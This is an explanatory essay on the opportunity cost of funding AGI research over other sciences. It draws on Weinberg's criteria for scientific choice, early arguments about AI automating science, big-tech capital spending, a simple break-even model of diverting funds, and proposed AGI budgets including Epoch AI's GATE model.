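# The opportunity cost of AGI investment: would moving research money from other sciences to AGI speed their breakthroughs?

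## What is being traded when money goes to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, at least as well as skilled people. Some people who expect AGI argue that, because it would do research far faster than people can, spending a dollar on building it first would do more for cancer research, fusion energy or physics than spending that dollar directly on those fields today. Critics reply that other kinds of work limit the pace of science, that AI itself grew out of other sciences, and that AGI will need continued progress in those sciences to be safe and beneficial.

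The dispute is about opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative someone gives up by committing money, time or people to one thing. Suppose a household has $3,000 in savings, an old boiler and a leaking roof. If it spends the money on a new boiler, the opportunity cost is the value of the roof repair it gave up. The holiday it might have bought with the same $3,000 does not add to the cost, because the household could have spent the money only once.

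The value of the alternative depends on its marginal return, meaning what the next dollar would add, which can differ greatly from what the average dollar has achieved so far. A field with an excellent record may already have all the money it can use but lack trained people or a good idea about what to try next, while a field with a poor record may be one affordable experiment away from a discovery. So fifty years of successes in cancer research and the recent progress in AI are not enough to establish what another million dollars would do for cancer research or AGI.

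### Four kinds of AI spending

The phrase "AI spending" covers at least four activities, and they have different costs and different benefits for science.

- Research aimed at AGI is the attempt to build a general system. It takes skilled researchers and a great deal of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Most of the benefit that its supporters promise to other sciences would come later, through the finished system.
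- AI applied to science usually means narrow scientific AI, a system built for one scientific task, such as predicting the structures of proteins. Biologists can use the results at once, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI.
- Data-centre construction is mostly capital expenditure (capex), that is, spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The finished centres run search engines, office software and chatbots as well as research.
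- Safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing harm. Part of it is alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. It need not bring AGI any sooner, though it bears on whether AGI would be worth having.

The same chip can train a general model one month and help design a drug the next, so AGI research is hard to separate from other uses of AI in a company's accounts. This argument has to separate them, because the proposal is to move money from other sciences to research aimed at AGI. Progress in protein prediction is therefore not evidence for the proposal, nor does a record year for data-centre construction show that governments have accepted it.

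### Diversion and new money

If an aunt offers the household $3,000 on condition that it buys a boiler, the household still has as much money for the roof as before. Similarly, new money for AGI leaves the budgets of other sciences unchanged. Diversion moves existing research money or researchers from those sciences to AGI, so they lose what AGI gains.

Diverting money from cancer research to AGI and spending new public money on AGI need different justifications. Someone who proposes diversion has to show that the next dollar does more good in AGI than in cancer research. Someone who proposes new public money has to show that AGI is a better use of it than whatever it would otherwise have paid for, perhaps schools, roads or lower taxes. That case can also be hard to make.

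Official labels are a poor guide to which of the two is happening. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most fields outside medicine, set up a technology directorate in March 2022, and Congress authorised extra money for it that August. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026 the directorate's funding grew by 46% and that of the six older research directorates fell by 16%, while the overall research account stayed the same size.

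The opportunity cost of private money depends on what its owners would otherwise have done with it. A technology company that cancels a data centre might build something else, buy back its shares or borrow less, but it does not send the savings to a cancer laboratory. Past profits cover only part of the AI build-out. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that the companies have been issuing unprecedented amounts of debt and selling equity to finance it, so part of the money would never have reached them without their AI plans. For most of that sum, the realistic alternative is some other investment.

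Private spending can still hurt other sciences without shrinking any grant, if AI companies outbid universities for people or equipment. Economists call this crowding out. It is a separate claim from diversion and needs separate evidence.

### The sums involved

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's patent and innovation agency, expects world spending on research and development (R&D) to reach $3.4 trillion in 2026 (The Straits Times, *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN*, 2026). Companies spent $1.5 trillion on R&D in 2025. Investors put $510 billion of venture capital into young companies that year, and 53% of it went to AI companies.

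The capital spending plans of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have changed during 2026. After first-quarter results, the total usually cited for the year was $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) attributes that count to the Financial Times. It was the upper end of what the companies expected, and Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) gave it as "as much as" $725 billion. By the end of October, the plans totaled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald's (2026) running commentary on these budgets. Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

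| What the money is for | Annual sum | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World R&D, all fields, public and private | $3.4 trillion | 2026, expected | The Straits Times |
| Corporate R&D worldwide (part of world R&D) | $1.5 trillion | 2025 | The Straits Times |
| Capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | $720–740 billion | 2026, plans as of October | Fitzgerald |
| Venture capital for AI companies | about $270 billion | 2025 | 53% of the total in The Straits Times |
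| US National Science Foundation | $8.75 billion | fiscal 2026 | Widder |

The four companies' capital spending is more than eighty times the NSF's budget, but the table does not show that science is losing that much to AGI. Capital expenditure buys buildings and machines, most of it is not research funding, and some of it has little to do with AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds the software company Oracle to the four and counts $755 billion for 2026, up from roughly $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. The earlier spending went to warehouses, logistics, offices and ordinary cloud computing, along with some AI. If spending on those non-AI needs has held steady, it could account for up to a fifth of the 2026 total.

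The totals also depend on accounting practices. Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2025 add up to $360 billion for the four companies, $50 billion less than the Financial Times count. Much of the difference probably comes from Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June. Some of the increase in spending also reflects higher prices and buys no extra computing. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's planned spending to more expensive memory chips.

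The 2026 forecast for world R&D is half a trillion dollars higher than WIPO's (2025) estimate of $2.87 trillion for 2024, but only part of that difference is real growth. At the real growth rates in ETV Bharat's *India Ranks 38th In Global Innovation Index 2026, Tops South Asia* (2026), just over 3.3% for 2025 and 3.6% for 2026, $2.87 trillion would grow to only about $3.1 trillion by 2026. The rest of the difference must come from a change of units, because WIPO's estimate is in constant 2015 prices, adjusted for differences in purchasing power between countries.

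No row in the table isolates safety research or research aimed at AGI. Venture capital comes closest, since some AGI developers raise money that way, but that row also includes every start-up that sells an AI product, and the money pays for marketing and office rent as well as research. The NSF funds only part of American public science, and the National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, has a budget several times as large. Every figure in the table is a total, so a funder cannot use it to work out what the next dollar would do.

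### How funders have compared sciences before

Governments had to choose between very different sciences long before anyone proposed an AGI budget. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, addressed this problem in the journal *Minerva* in 1963. His version for physicists, *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), asked how a government should decide between, for example, high-energy physics and oceanography. A National Institutes of Health anthology for research administrators, *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, later reprinted the essay with its sequel.

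American federal spending on R&D grew from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. While budgets grew at that rate, officials could approve nearly every request. Weinberg expected the growth to end, and he distrusted the usual way of choosing what to fund, which was to ask a panel of specialists, because specialists consider their own field important. On such panels, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same."

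He proposed two sets of criteria. Internal criteria concern how well a field's scientists do the work, including whether the field is ripe for exploitation and whether its people are competent. Only specialists can judge these. External criteria come from outside the field and concern why anyone should pursue it at all. They are technological merit, meaning that the research serves a worthwhile practical end; social merit, meaning that it serves human welfare and values; and scientific merit, which he defined as how much the field contributes to the sciences around it. By this last criterion, a field deserves more support than an isolated one if ignorance in it limits the understanding of other fields.

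Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight. He thought good marks on the internal criteria were necessary but not sufficient for large-scale public support. He was happy, however, to see small projects funded on internal merit alone, much as society supports some artists and musicians.

He then graded five fields. Molecular biology got an A+ for scientific merit because genetics, cytology and microbiology all depended on it. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty of interesting work to do, but he rated it poorly because he saw few results that helped the rest of science and almost none that helped human welfare. He also thought it used a great deal of money and, more importantly, many talented people whom other fields could have used. He considered crewed space flight similarly remote from the rest of science and from human welfare. The behavioural sciences mattered to every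 part of human life, but he doubted that their practitioners knew how to attack the main problems, so he was content that they received little support. He rated nuclear energy, his own field, very highly and admitted he was biased.

A field can receive a high grade for merit and still gain little from additional money. Weinberg wanted molecular biology to have as much public support as it could absorb, but in the same passage he observed that a shortage of graduate students and research fellows, rather than of money, was limiting its growth.

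He conceded that the scheme has an obvious weakness, since people often learn only much later what one science does for another. When physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody guessed that it would become a standard tool for working out chemical structures. Even so, D. Allan Bromley, science adviser to President George H. W. Bush from 1989 to 1993, still recommended that funding panels use criteria of this kind, and he set them out for a new generation of physicists in *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* (Bromley, 2003).

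In the sequel, Weinberg added the rule that applied science should compete with other means to the same end. Money for slowing population growth could go to fertility research or to handing out existing contraceptives, and that choice had nothing to do with the budget for studying the genetic code. By the same rule, a program that predicts protein structures competes with laboratory methods of finding them. Weinberg knew that separate budgets would not end all rivalry, since basic and applied science often need the same people. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II*, a set of notes on the two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that research can be both deep and practical, so the line between the two budgets is less clear than Weinberg supposed.

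### The case for AGI as an external case

In Weinberg's terms, the argument for moving money to AGI is almost entirely external. Its supporters say an oncologist should give up a grant because AGI would do oncology, not because AI research is well run or intelligent machines are interesting. This is a claim of scientific merit on the largest scale, since the neighbouring fields that would benefit include every science. It depends on the bottleneck test, because AGI would relieve a shortage of skilled thinking but would do much less about a shortage of patients, experiments or instruments.

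Supporters can cite Weinberg's example of X-rays to argue that an invention can be valuable for what it does for other fields. The discovery of X-rays added something to the theory of light, but he thought it mattered chiefly because it let scientists see what they had been unable to see. Opponents can point to his warning that waiting for "fallout" from an entirely different field is an overrated way to solve a technological problem. A cancer funder who pays for AGI could seem to be doing just that. Supporters can answer that helping other sciences is the purpose of the plan, not a lucky by-product. That is a fair answer, but it makes their case depend on a forecast, while Weinberg could judge X-rays by their results.

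Internal criteria therefore still matter, especially ripeness, meaning whether a field is ready for progress. Weinberg recalled that the United States began a rather large effort to control nuclear fusion in 1952 because people thought success was much closer than it turned out to be. The plan was weak because it misjudged the field's ripeness, not because fusion power lacked benefits.

To counter specialists' bias, he proposed putting people from neighbouring fields on every panel. For AGI, that would mean asking AI researchers whether more money would bring it sooner, and asking cancer biologists and fusion physicists how much of their work AGI could speed up.

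## Why might funding AGI help other sciences more than funding them directly?

The idea that a thinking machine would do scientists' work is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

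Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. Its builders could educate it and have it design a larger and far more economical successor. Good expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" from then on, with human scientists in a secondary role. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be worth even a very high cost.

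The order of those costs matters when deciding where to spend the next dollar. If Good was right, a funder would spend most of the money reaching the intelligence of a lizard, which is not enough to play draughts. Stopping there would forgo nearly all the benefit, which comes from the last small sum.

Good admitted that machines might be useful only for retrieving information and similar work, though he thought even that would transform research. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The same doubt applies to any field where something other than a lack of intelligence is holding scientists back.

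The version people now quote is from 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Gizmodo observed that discussions of AI nearly always include this argument. They often omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

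Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He then wrote that to design one, people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Good, who first made the argument, therefore expected AGI to depend on progress in another science. Vernor Vinge later introduced Good's definition to new readers in his essay *Technological Singularity*. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence was the essential part of the singularity, and that without it people would get more technical riches than they could properly absorb.

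### From a thought experiment to a business plan

In 2010, Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to investors with a two-step plan: solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he explained that solving intelligence meant building AGI and that "everything else" meant science and medicine in particular. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but he decided that there were too many big questions for one lifetime and that he would do better to build tools to help the best scientists work faster on all of them. He was judging the opportunity cost of his own career, not of research funding.

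DeepMind turned to science without waiting for AGI. After its program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, the company started AlphaFold, a narrow scientific AI that predicts protein structures. AlphaFold depended on other people's science. Hassabis credited 50 years of painstaking work by structural biologists, who had determined about 150,000 protein structures, and said DeepMind had relied on public data to train the first version.

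In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement," or PASTA, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He meant one AI system, or many together, that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose the term partly to avoid disputes about AGI, since he thought something narrower could have the same effect.

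Karnofsky argues that a shortage of minds limits innovation. Computers already help, but people still have to do some of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. They could also find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would then produce more ideas, including ideas for making PASTA cheaper still. He later identified the weakest point in this reasoning in *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he asked what would follow if AI could automate only 99% of what scientific progress requires.

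He expected different kinds of AI system to take on more and more tasks over time, each with its own way of earning money, and did not think building PASTA would require a single huge project. If he is right, customers would pay for much of the development, and governments would not have to cut other research to finance it.

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, applied similar reasoning to climate change in October 2024. Business Insider reported that, when asked whether the world could meet AI's energy demand without disregarding conservation goals, Schmidt said the world would miss its climate goals anyway because people are not organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* gives net-zero emissions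 by 2050 as an example of the goals he doubted. Schmidt was discussing energy and emissions and did not mention research budgets.

A month before Schmidt spoke, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a comparable promise in an essay in which he looked forward to "fixing the climate" and solving the mysteries of physics (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that Schmidt has a large stake in companies that build AI, and questioned whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet.

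### Does anyone propose taking money from other sciences?

Hardly anyone explicitly proposes moving research money from other sciences to AGI. Good, Hassabis, Karnofsky and Schmidt all expected advanced AI to help with other problems, but in these works and remarks none of them asked a government to move grant money from oncologists or physicists to AI developers.

*PASTA and Progress*, a post on a forum for people who study how to speed up economic and scientific progress, comes close to arguing that funding AGI would help other sciences more than funding them directly. Its author worries that ordinary growth policies, including more and better R&D spending, would make only a modest difference compared with PASTA, meaning AI that automates science. But the author opposes simply building PASTA, because misaligned AI could threaten civilisation, and suggests working on alignment and AI policy.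 The author ends by asking whether it would be silly to be working on NSF spending when the takeoff begins, but still supports that spending.

Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety*, a short wiki entry, describes the bolder position that AGI would solve all other problems, so people should build it as fast as possible and not worry about safety. The entry's author doubts this. It quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety. Tallinn said he concentrates on AI safety rather than biological risks partly because safe, powerful AI would probably help with biological risks too, whereas dealing with biological risks would leave the danger from AI in place. This is a reason to choose one field over another, but the field he chose was safety research, so his reasoning does not support paying for faster AGI. He did not believe the gamble on fast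 AGI was worth taking, though he did not rule out that it was.

People who oppose moving research money to AGI have made the bluntest statements of the case for it. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) summed up the attitude he met in Washington and Silicon Valley as "Why use resources today if the rest of our problems are solved tomorrow?" Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, replied that a superintelligence would still need knowledge of the world, and that research cuts could remove the instruments and talented people that supply it.

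Some people want to move money and compute from AGI development to other sciences. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, calls for AI developers to use at least 75% of their compute to serve businesses, researchers and the public, and less to have AI systems build their own successors. It cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% to run their systems for users. It also urges President Trump to focus the Genesis Mission, a federal program of AI for science, on curing cancer before his term ends. Supporters of AGI funding have similar hopes for AI in medicine, but disagree with the piece about whether to use today's systems on disease now or build better ones first.

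### The premises

Nobody has set out the proposal in full, so its premises have to combine these writers' arguments with the further assumptions that moving the money would require.

1. AGI is feasible.
2. More money would bring it sooner.
3. Once AGI is available, it would multiply the pace of other sciences.
4. The fields that pay for it would lose less from the cut than they would gain from AGI's earlier arrival.
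5. The earlier arrival would not raise the risk of disaster by so much that it cancels the gain.

If all five conditions hold, moving money to AGI brings breakthroughs in the other sciences sooner. A supporter can relax the condition on losses by counting gains to science as a whole. A loss in chemistry might then be acceptable if medicine gained more. This is a weaker claim, and a chemist would have less reason to agree to it.

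The writers above focused mostly on whether AGI is feasible and how much it would speed up science. They wrote much less about what an extra dollar would do, and very little about the losses in the fields whose funding would be cut, although the case for diverting money depends on those losses.

On feasibility, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, cites a March 2025 survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now old for this field, and the question covered only one way of reaching AGI. More recently, Townhall credited unreleased systems from OpenAI and Anthropic with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. If those results hold up, they are a better guide to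 whether AGI is feasible than to how much it would speed up medicine, because mathematics does not require clinical trials.

A system could match people at every intellectual task without making science much faster. In *The US can lose the modern tech arms race*, Washburne considers it unproven that neural networks can reach AGI, and also unproven that AGI would then generate new technologies by itself. Washburne previously worked on AI at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government lab for national security research.

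People also mean different things when they say that AI will cure cancer. According to The Argument's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, Hassabis means tools such as AlphaFold that speed up protein prediction and drug discovery, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on AI systems that train better AI systems until one is capable enough to solve everything. Only Amodei's route gives cancer funders a reason to fund AGI. *Must AI cure cancer?* describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI, which found an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with about 6% historically. If that difference lasts, it is a reason to spend more on AI within drug research, though it could be mistaken for evidence for Amodei's route.

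### An argument to end all arguments?

AI Now mainly objects to how people use the promise of AGI in public debate. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because the goal is so abstract and absolute that it takes priority by default over every other means and end. Its example is Schmidt on climate change. AI Now argues that treating the climate as a problem waiting for a technical solution hides the need for political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes.

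AI Now also complains that AGI's promoters face a lower standard of proof than earlier enthusiasts for technical solutions, who at least had to show how their technology would solve the problem. It points out that the promise of imminent AGI helps companies raise money. It also suggests that the promoters' reasoning leads to the conclusion that the federal government might not need to fund science at all, if AGI will deliver the discoveries that Amodei promises. AI Now does not name anyone who has proposed this.

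Its criticism has some support from people who like the technology. *Must AI cure cancer?*, written for readers who favour faster growth, says that enthusiasts, including AI company chiefs, use the prospect of a world without cancer to justify nearly any downside, as well as continued massive investment in infrastructure.

The best reply is that AI Now has described a version of the argument without any numbers in it. Karnofsky does explain how the speed-up would happen, and readers can test his explanation on a particular field by asking whether a shortage of skilled minds holds it back. Such a shortage may well not be what limits climate policy, in which case AI Now's objection to Schmidt is a good one, but it may hold back a field with far more data than its researchers can analyse.

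If supporters state how much AGI would speed up research and how much sooner their money would bring it, opponents could use those figures to prove them wrong. Funding AGI is better than every other use of the money only if the speed-up has no limit. Getting AGI even one day sooner would then make up for any cut to today's research on problems that people would not have solved before AGI arrived. If the speed-up is finite, moving money to AGI can delay breakthroughs overall, and simple algebra shows when it would.

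### When does diversion pay?

Consider one field and one unsolved problem in it. The model needs five quantities:

- *T* is the number of years until AGI arrives if nobody diverts any money.
- *d* is the number of years by which diversion brings AGI forward.
- *k* is the speed-up factor, meaning how many times faster the field advances once AGI is available.
- *r* is the fraction of its normal pace that the field keeps, before AGI, after losing money. If *r* is 0.9, the field moves 10% more slowly.
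- *W* is the work left on the problem, in years at the field's normal pace.

All the values below are illustrative. They make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not forecasts.

Suppose first that the problem is too big for people to solve before AGI arrives, so *W* is greater than *T*. Without diversion, the field completes *T* years of work by the time AGI arrives and has *W* − *T* left. It then works *k* times faster, so the solution comes after this many years:

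*T* + (*W* − *T*)/*k*

With diversion, AGI arrives after *T* − *d* years. By then the field has completed only *r*(*T* − *d*) years of work, so the solution comes after:

(*T* − *d*) + (*W* − *r*(*T* − *d*))/*k*

Subtracting the time with diversion from the time without it gives the number of years saved:

*d* − (*T*(1 − *r*) + *rd*)/*k*

Diversion helps if this number is greater than zero. Multiplying by *k* and collecting the terms in *d* gives the break-even condition:

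*d* > *T*(1 − *r*)/(*k* − *r*)

*W* has dropped out, so the size of the problem makes no difference as long as AGI arrives before people solve it.

If *T* = 10 and *r* = 0.9, the field does one year's less work over ten years than it otherwise would. If *k* is 10, AGI makes up that lost year in about five weeks, and diversion is worthwhile if it brings AGI forward by more than 40 days. If AGI only doubles the field's pace, the threshold rises to 11 months. With a speed-up of 20%, it is 3.3 years, a third of the whole wait. A deeper cut raises all three thresholds.

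| Speed-up factor (*k*) | Field keeps 90% of its pace | Field keeps 75% of its pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 | 11 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 40 days | 99 days |
| 100 | 4 days | 9 days |

*How much sooner AGI must arrive for diversion to break even, if it would otherwise arrive in ten years.*

Moving money to AGI usually delays the solution, however, if people would have solved the problem before AGI arrives. If the problem needs five more years of work, a field slowed to 90% of its pace takes about 5.6 years, so the solution comes nearly seven months late. AGI arrives too late to make up for this delay. The exception is a problem that people would have solved shortly before AGI, where moving the money can still help if it brings AGI forward to a date before the solution was due.

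Most fields have both kinds of problem. If diversion brings AGI forward by a year, with *k* at 10 and *r* at 0.9, a problem that would still have been unsolved after the ten-year wait is solved nearly ten months sooner, but the five-year problem is solved nearly seven months late. A funder has to weigh people the field could have helped soon against people with conditions that nobody is close to curing.

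The formula also assumes that AGI will arrive. Suppose a funder diverts money for ten years, AGI does not arrive, and the funder then restores the old budget. The field is a year behind, with no benefit from AGI to make up for the delay. In the example where success would save nearly ten months, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the funder is more than about 55% sure that AGI will arrive on schedule.

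This also assumes that the cut doesn't make the field less able to use AGI. It might, if it closes laboratories or drives away people whom AGI would need. If the damage lowers the field's speed-up factor from 10 to 9, the threshold for a problem that needs 30 years of work rises from 40 days to about 135. The threshold then also depends on the size of the problem, because the field keeps losing time for as long as it works at the lower speed.

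New money for AGI is easier to justify in this model. It keeps *r* at 1, which makes the threshold zero, so any speed-up leaves the other sciences better off. The model omits whatever else the money would have paid for.

### Could a real budget move AGI's arrival far enough?

Forty days in ten years seems a low threshold. To see whether a real transfer could meet it, we can suppose that the US government closed the NSF and gave its $8.75 billion a year to AGI developers. That would add 1.2% to the capital expenditure of up to $725 billion that the four largest technology companies were planning for 2026.

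How much sooner AGI would arrive depends on how much extra money speeds up progress. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of spending, developers need four times the money to go twice as fast, and 1.2% more spending makes progress about 0.6% faster. If AGI would take ten years at constant spending, the extra money would cut that to about 9.94 years, a gain of about 22 days.

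The fields that the NSF supports also get money from elsewhere, so they would not stop without NSF money. Suppose they keep 75% of their pace and *k* is 10. Their threshold in the table above is then 99 days, far more than the 22 days they get. With *d* = 0.06 years, the formula for time saved gives a loss of about 0.19 years, or 71 days, for such a field. A field that received nothing from the NSF keeps its full pace (*r* = 1) and gains about 0.05 years, or 20 days.

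Science as a whole could still come out ahead if most of what people hope to get from it lies in the fields that keep their money. Let *s* be the share of the total value at stake that lies in the fields that lose money. Diversion pays if the gains outweigh the losses:

(1 − *s*) × 0.054 > *s* × 0.195

This holds when *s* is below about 22%. Someone who expects most of the benefit to come from medicine, which the NSF mostly does not fund, might accept those terms, but someone who thinks medicine depends heavily on chemistry, physics and basic biology probably would not.

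Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | AGI arrives sooner by | A field that loses money | A field that keeps its money | Diversion pays if the fields that lose money hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 22 days | loses 71 days | gains 20 days | less than 22% of the value |
| AGI only doubles the pace of science | 22 days | loses 1.2 years | gains 11 days | less than 2.4% |
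| Progress is proportional to spending | 44 days | loses 51 days | gains 39 days | less than 43% |
| The cut slows fields by only 5% | 22 days | gains 1.5 days | gains 20 days | any share |
| Only $100 billion a year is speeding up AGI | 150 days | gains 47 days | gains 135 days | any share |

The last two rows are plausible. Other countries and other American funders would keep paying for the same sciences, so the worldwide pace of a field might fall by much less than a quarter. The $725 billion also pays for many things other than progress toward AGI. If only $100 billion of it brings AGI closer, adding the NSF's budget would increase that spending by 8.75%, and at *k* = 10 even the fields that lost their grants would benefit overall.

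Other changes weaken the case for diverting money to AGI. The four companies' capital spending rose by 77% in one year, and if the total doubled, the NSF's money would bring AGI only about 11 days closer. Under the starting assumptions, AGI would have to speed up science about 43 times, not ten times, for the fields that gave up the money to benefit.

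## How large an annual AGI budget has been proposed?

The annual sums that people have put forward for AGI range from about $5 million to about $25 trillion. The smaller ones are requests to a funder. The larger ones are mostly forecasts of what companies will spend anyway, and the largest comes from an economic model whose makers call that result unrealistic.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, asked for about $5 million a year to build an "AGI toddler" with his open-source software OpenCog, then teach it, study it and develop more advanced systems from it. He also estimated that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his design could reach human-level AGI, and said that this did not require funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Since $10 million is about 0.1 per cent of the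 NSF's annual budget, moving that much to AGI would take little from other sciences.

In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group, made up of two Democrats and two Republicans, urged Congress to raise public spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the senators wanted to use "emergency" appropriations, which Congress can add to the ordinary budget. They were therefore proposing new money rather than money diverted from other research. The proposal covered AI research in general, not AGI in particular.

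In 2021, AIP reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Part of the money would go through a new National Technology Foundation, alongside the NSF. That $32 billion is more than three and a half times the NSF's budget for fiscal 2026, so Congress could not have funded it by redirecting NSF grants.

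In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, with long government contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. It did not propose an annual budget. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, published a memo on AGI for the incoming administration.

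In his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast, rather than requested, AI investment of a trillion dollars a year, most of it private. Wachter and Wachter put capital expenditure by the four big technology companies and Oracle at $226 billion in 2024 and a planned $755 billion in 2026. They estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, based on contracts, leases and revenue targets, since none of the five has given formal guidance for that year. That would exceed Aschenbrenner's figure, although not all of the money will go to AI.

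Other forecasts are higher. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei's prediction that the industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. They also cite Elon Musk, who expects companies to be adding a few hundred gigawatts of AI computing in space every year within about five years. At Wachter and Wachter's figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, adding 300 gigawatts a year would cost $3.75 trillion annually. Another estimate of the cost is as high as $40 billion per gigawatt. Amodei and Musk both lead companies that stand to gain if investors believe their forecasts.

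The largest figure comes from the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025. The announcement, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), reports that the model's default settings immediately put 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho, who had both worked on the model, gave its optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025).

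| Who | Annual sum | Kind of figure | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | $5–10 million | Request | Any willing funder |
| Senate AI Working Group | $32 billion | Recommendation | New public money |
| US-China Commission | None given | Recommendation | Public |
| Aschenbrenner | $1 trillion | Forecast | Mostly private |
| Amodei | Several trillion dollars | Forecast | Mostly private |
| GATE, with cautious investors | About $16 trillion | Model output | Consumption and ordinary capital |
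| GATE, default | $25 trillion | Model output | Consumption and ordinary capital |

None of these proposals takes its money from other sciences, and the largest, GATE's $25 trillion, could not. The world's total R&D spending for 2026, including AI, is $3.4 trillion, less than a seventh of that amount.

### How GATE turns money into output

In GATE, a single imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. The planner divides each year's output among consumption, computing hardware, research on better hardware, research on better software, and ordinary capital such as factories, so a dollar for AI must come out of consumption or ordinary capital.

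The planner first turns money into compute. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), starts from the Nvidia H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and can perform roughly 3 × 10²² calculations a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. Buying huge numbers of chips at once costs more per chip, because chip factories take around two years to build and depend on specialised equipment. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

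Research lowers the cost. Better hardware means that new chips do more calculations per dollar, while better software gets more from every chip, including those already installed. Epoch AI combines the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If the planner doubles the number of chips and researchers halve the calculations needed to train a given AI system, effective compute quadruples.

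The model then ranks all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest, and AI learns to do them in that order as the planner trains systems with more effective compute. Once automation begins to spread, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all.

On their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, give the defaults for these settings as 10% of tasks automated at the start and 10³⁶ calculations for full automation. They put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 10²⁵ calculations. Under the rule, if automation started to spread at 10³⁰ calculations, for example, the remaining 90% of tasks would be spread over six tenfold increases, each adding 15 percentage points. AI could then do 55% of all tasks at 10³³.

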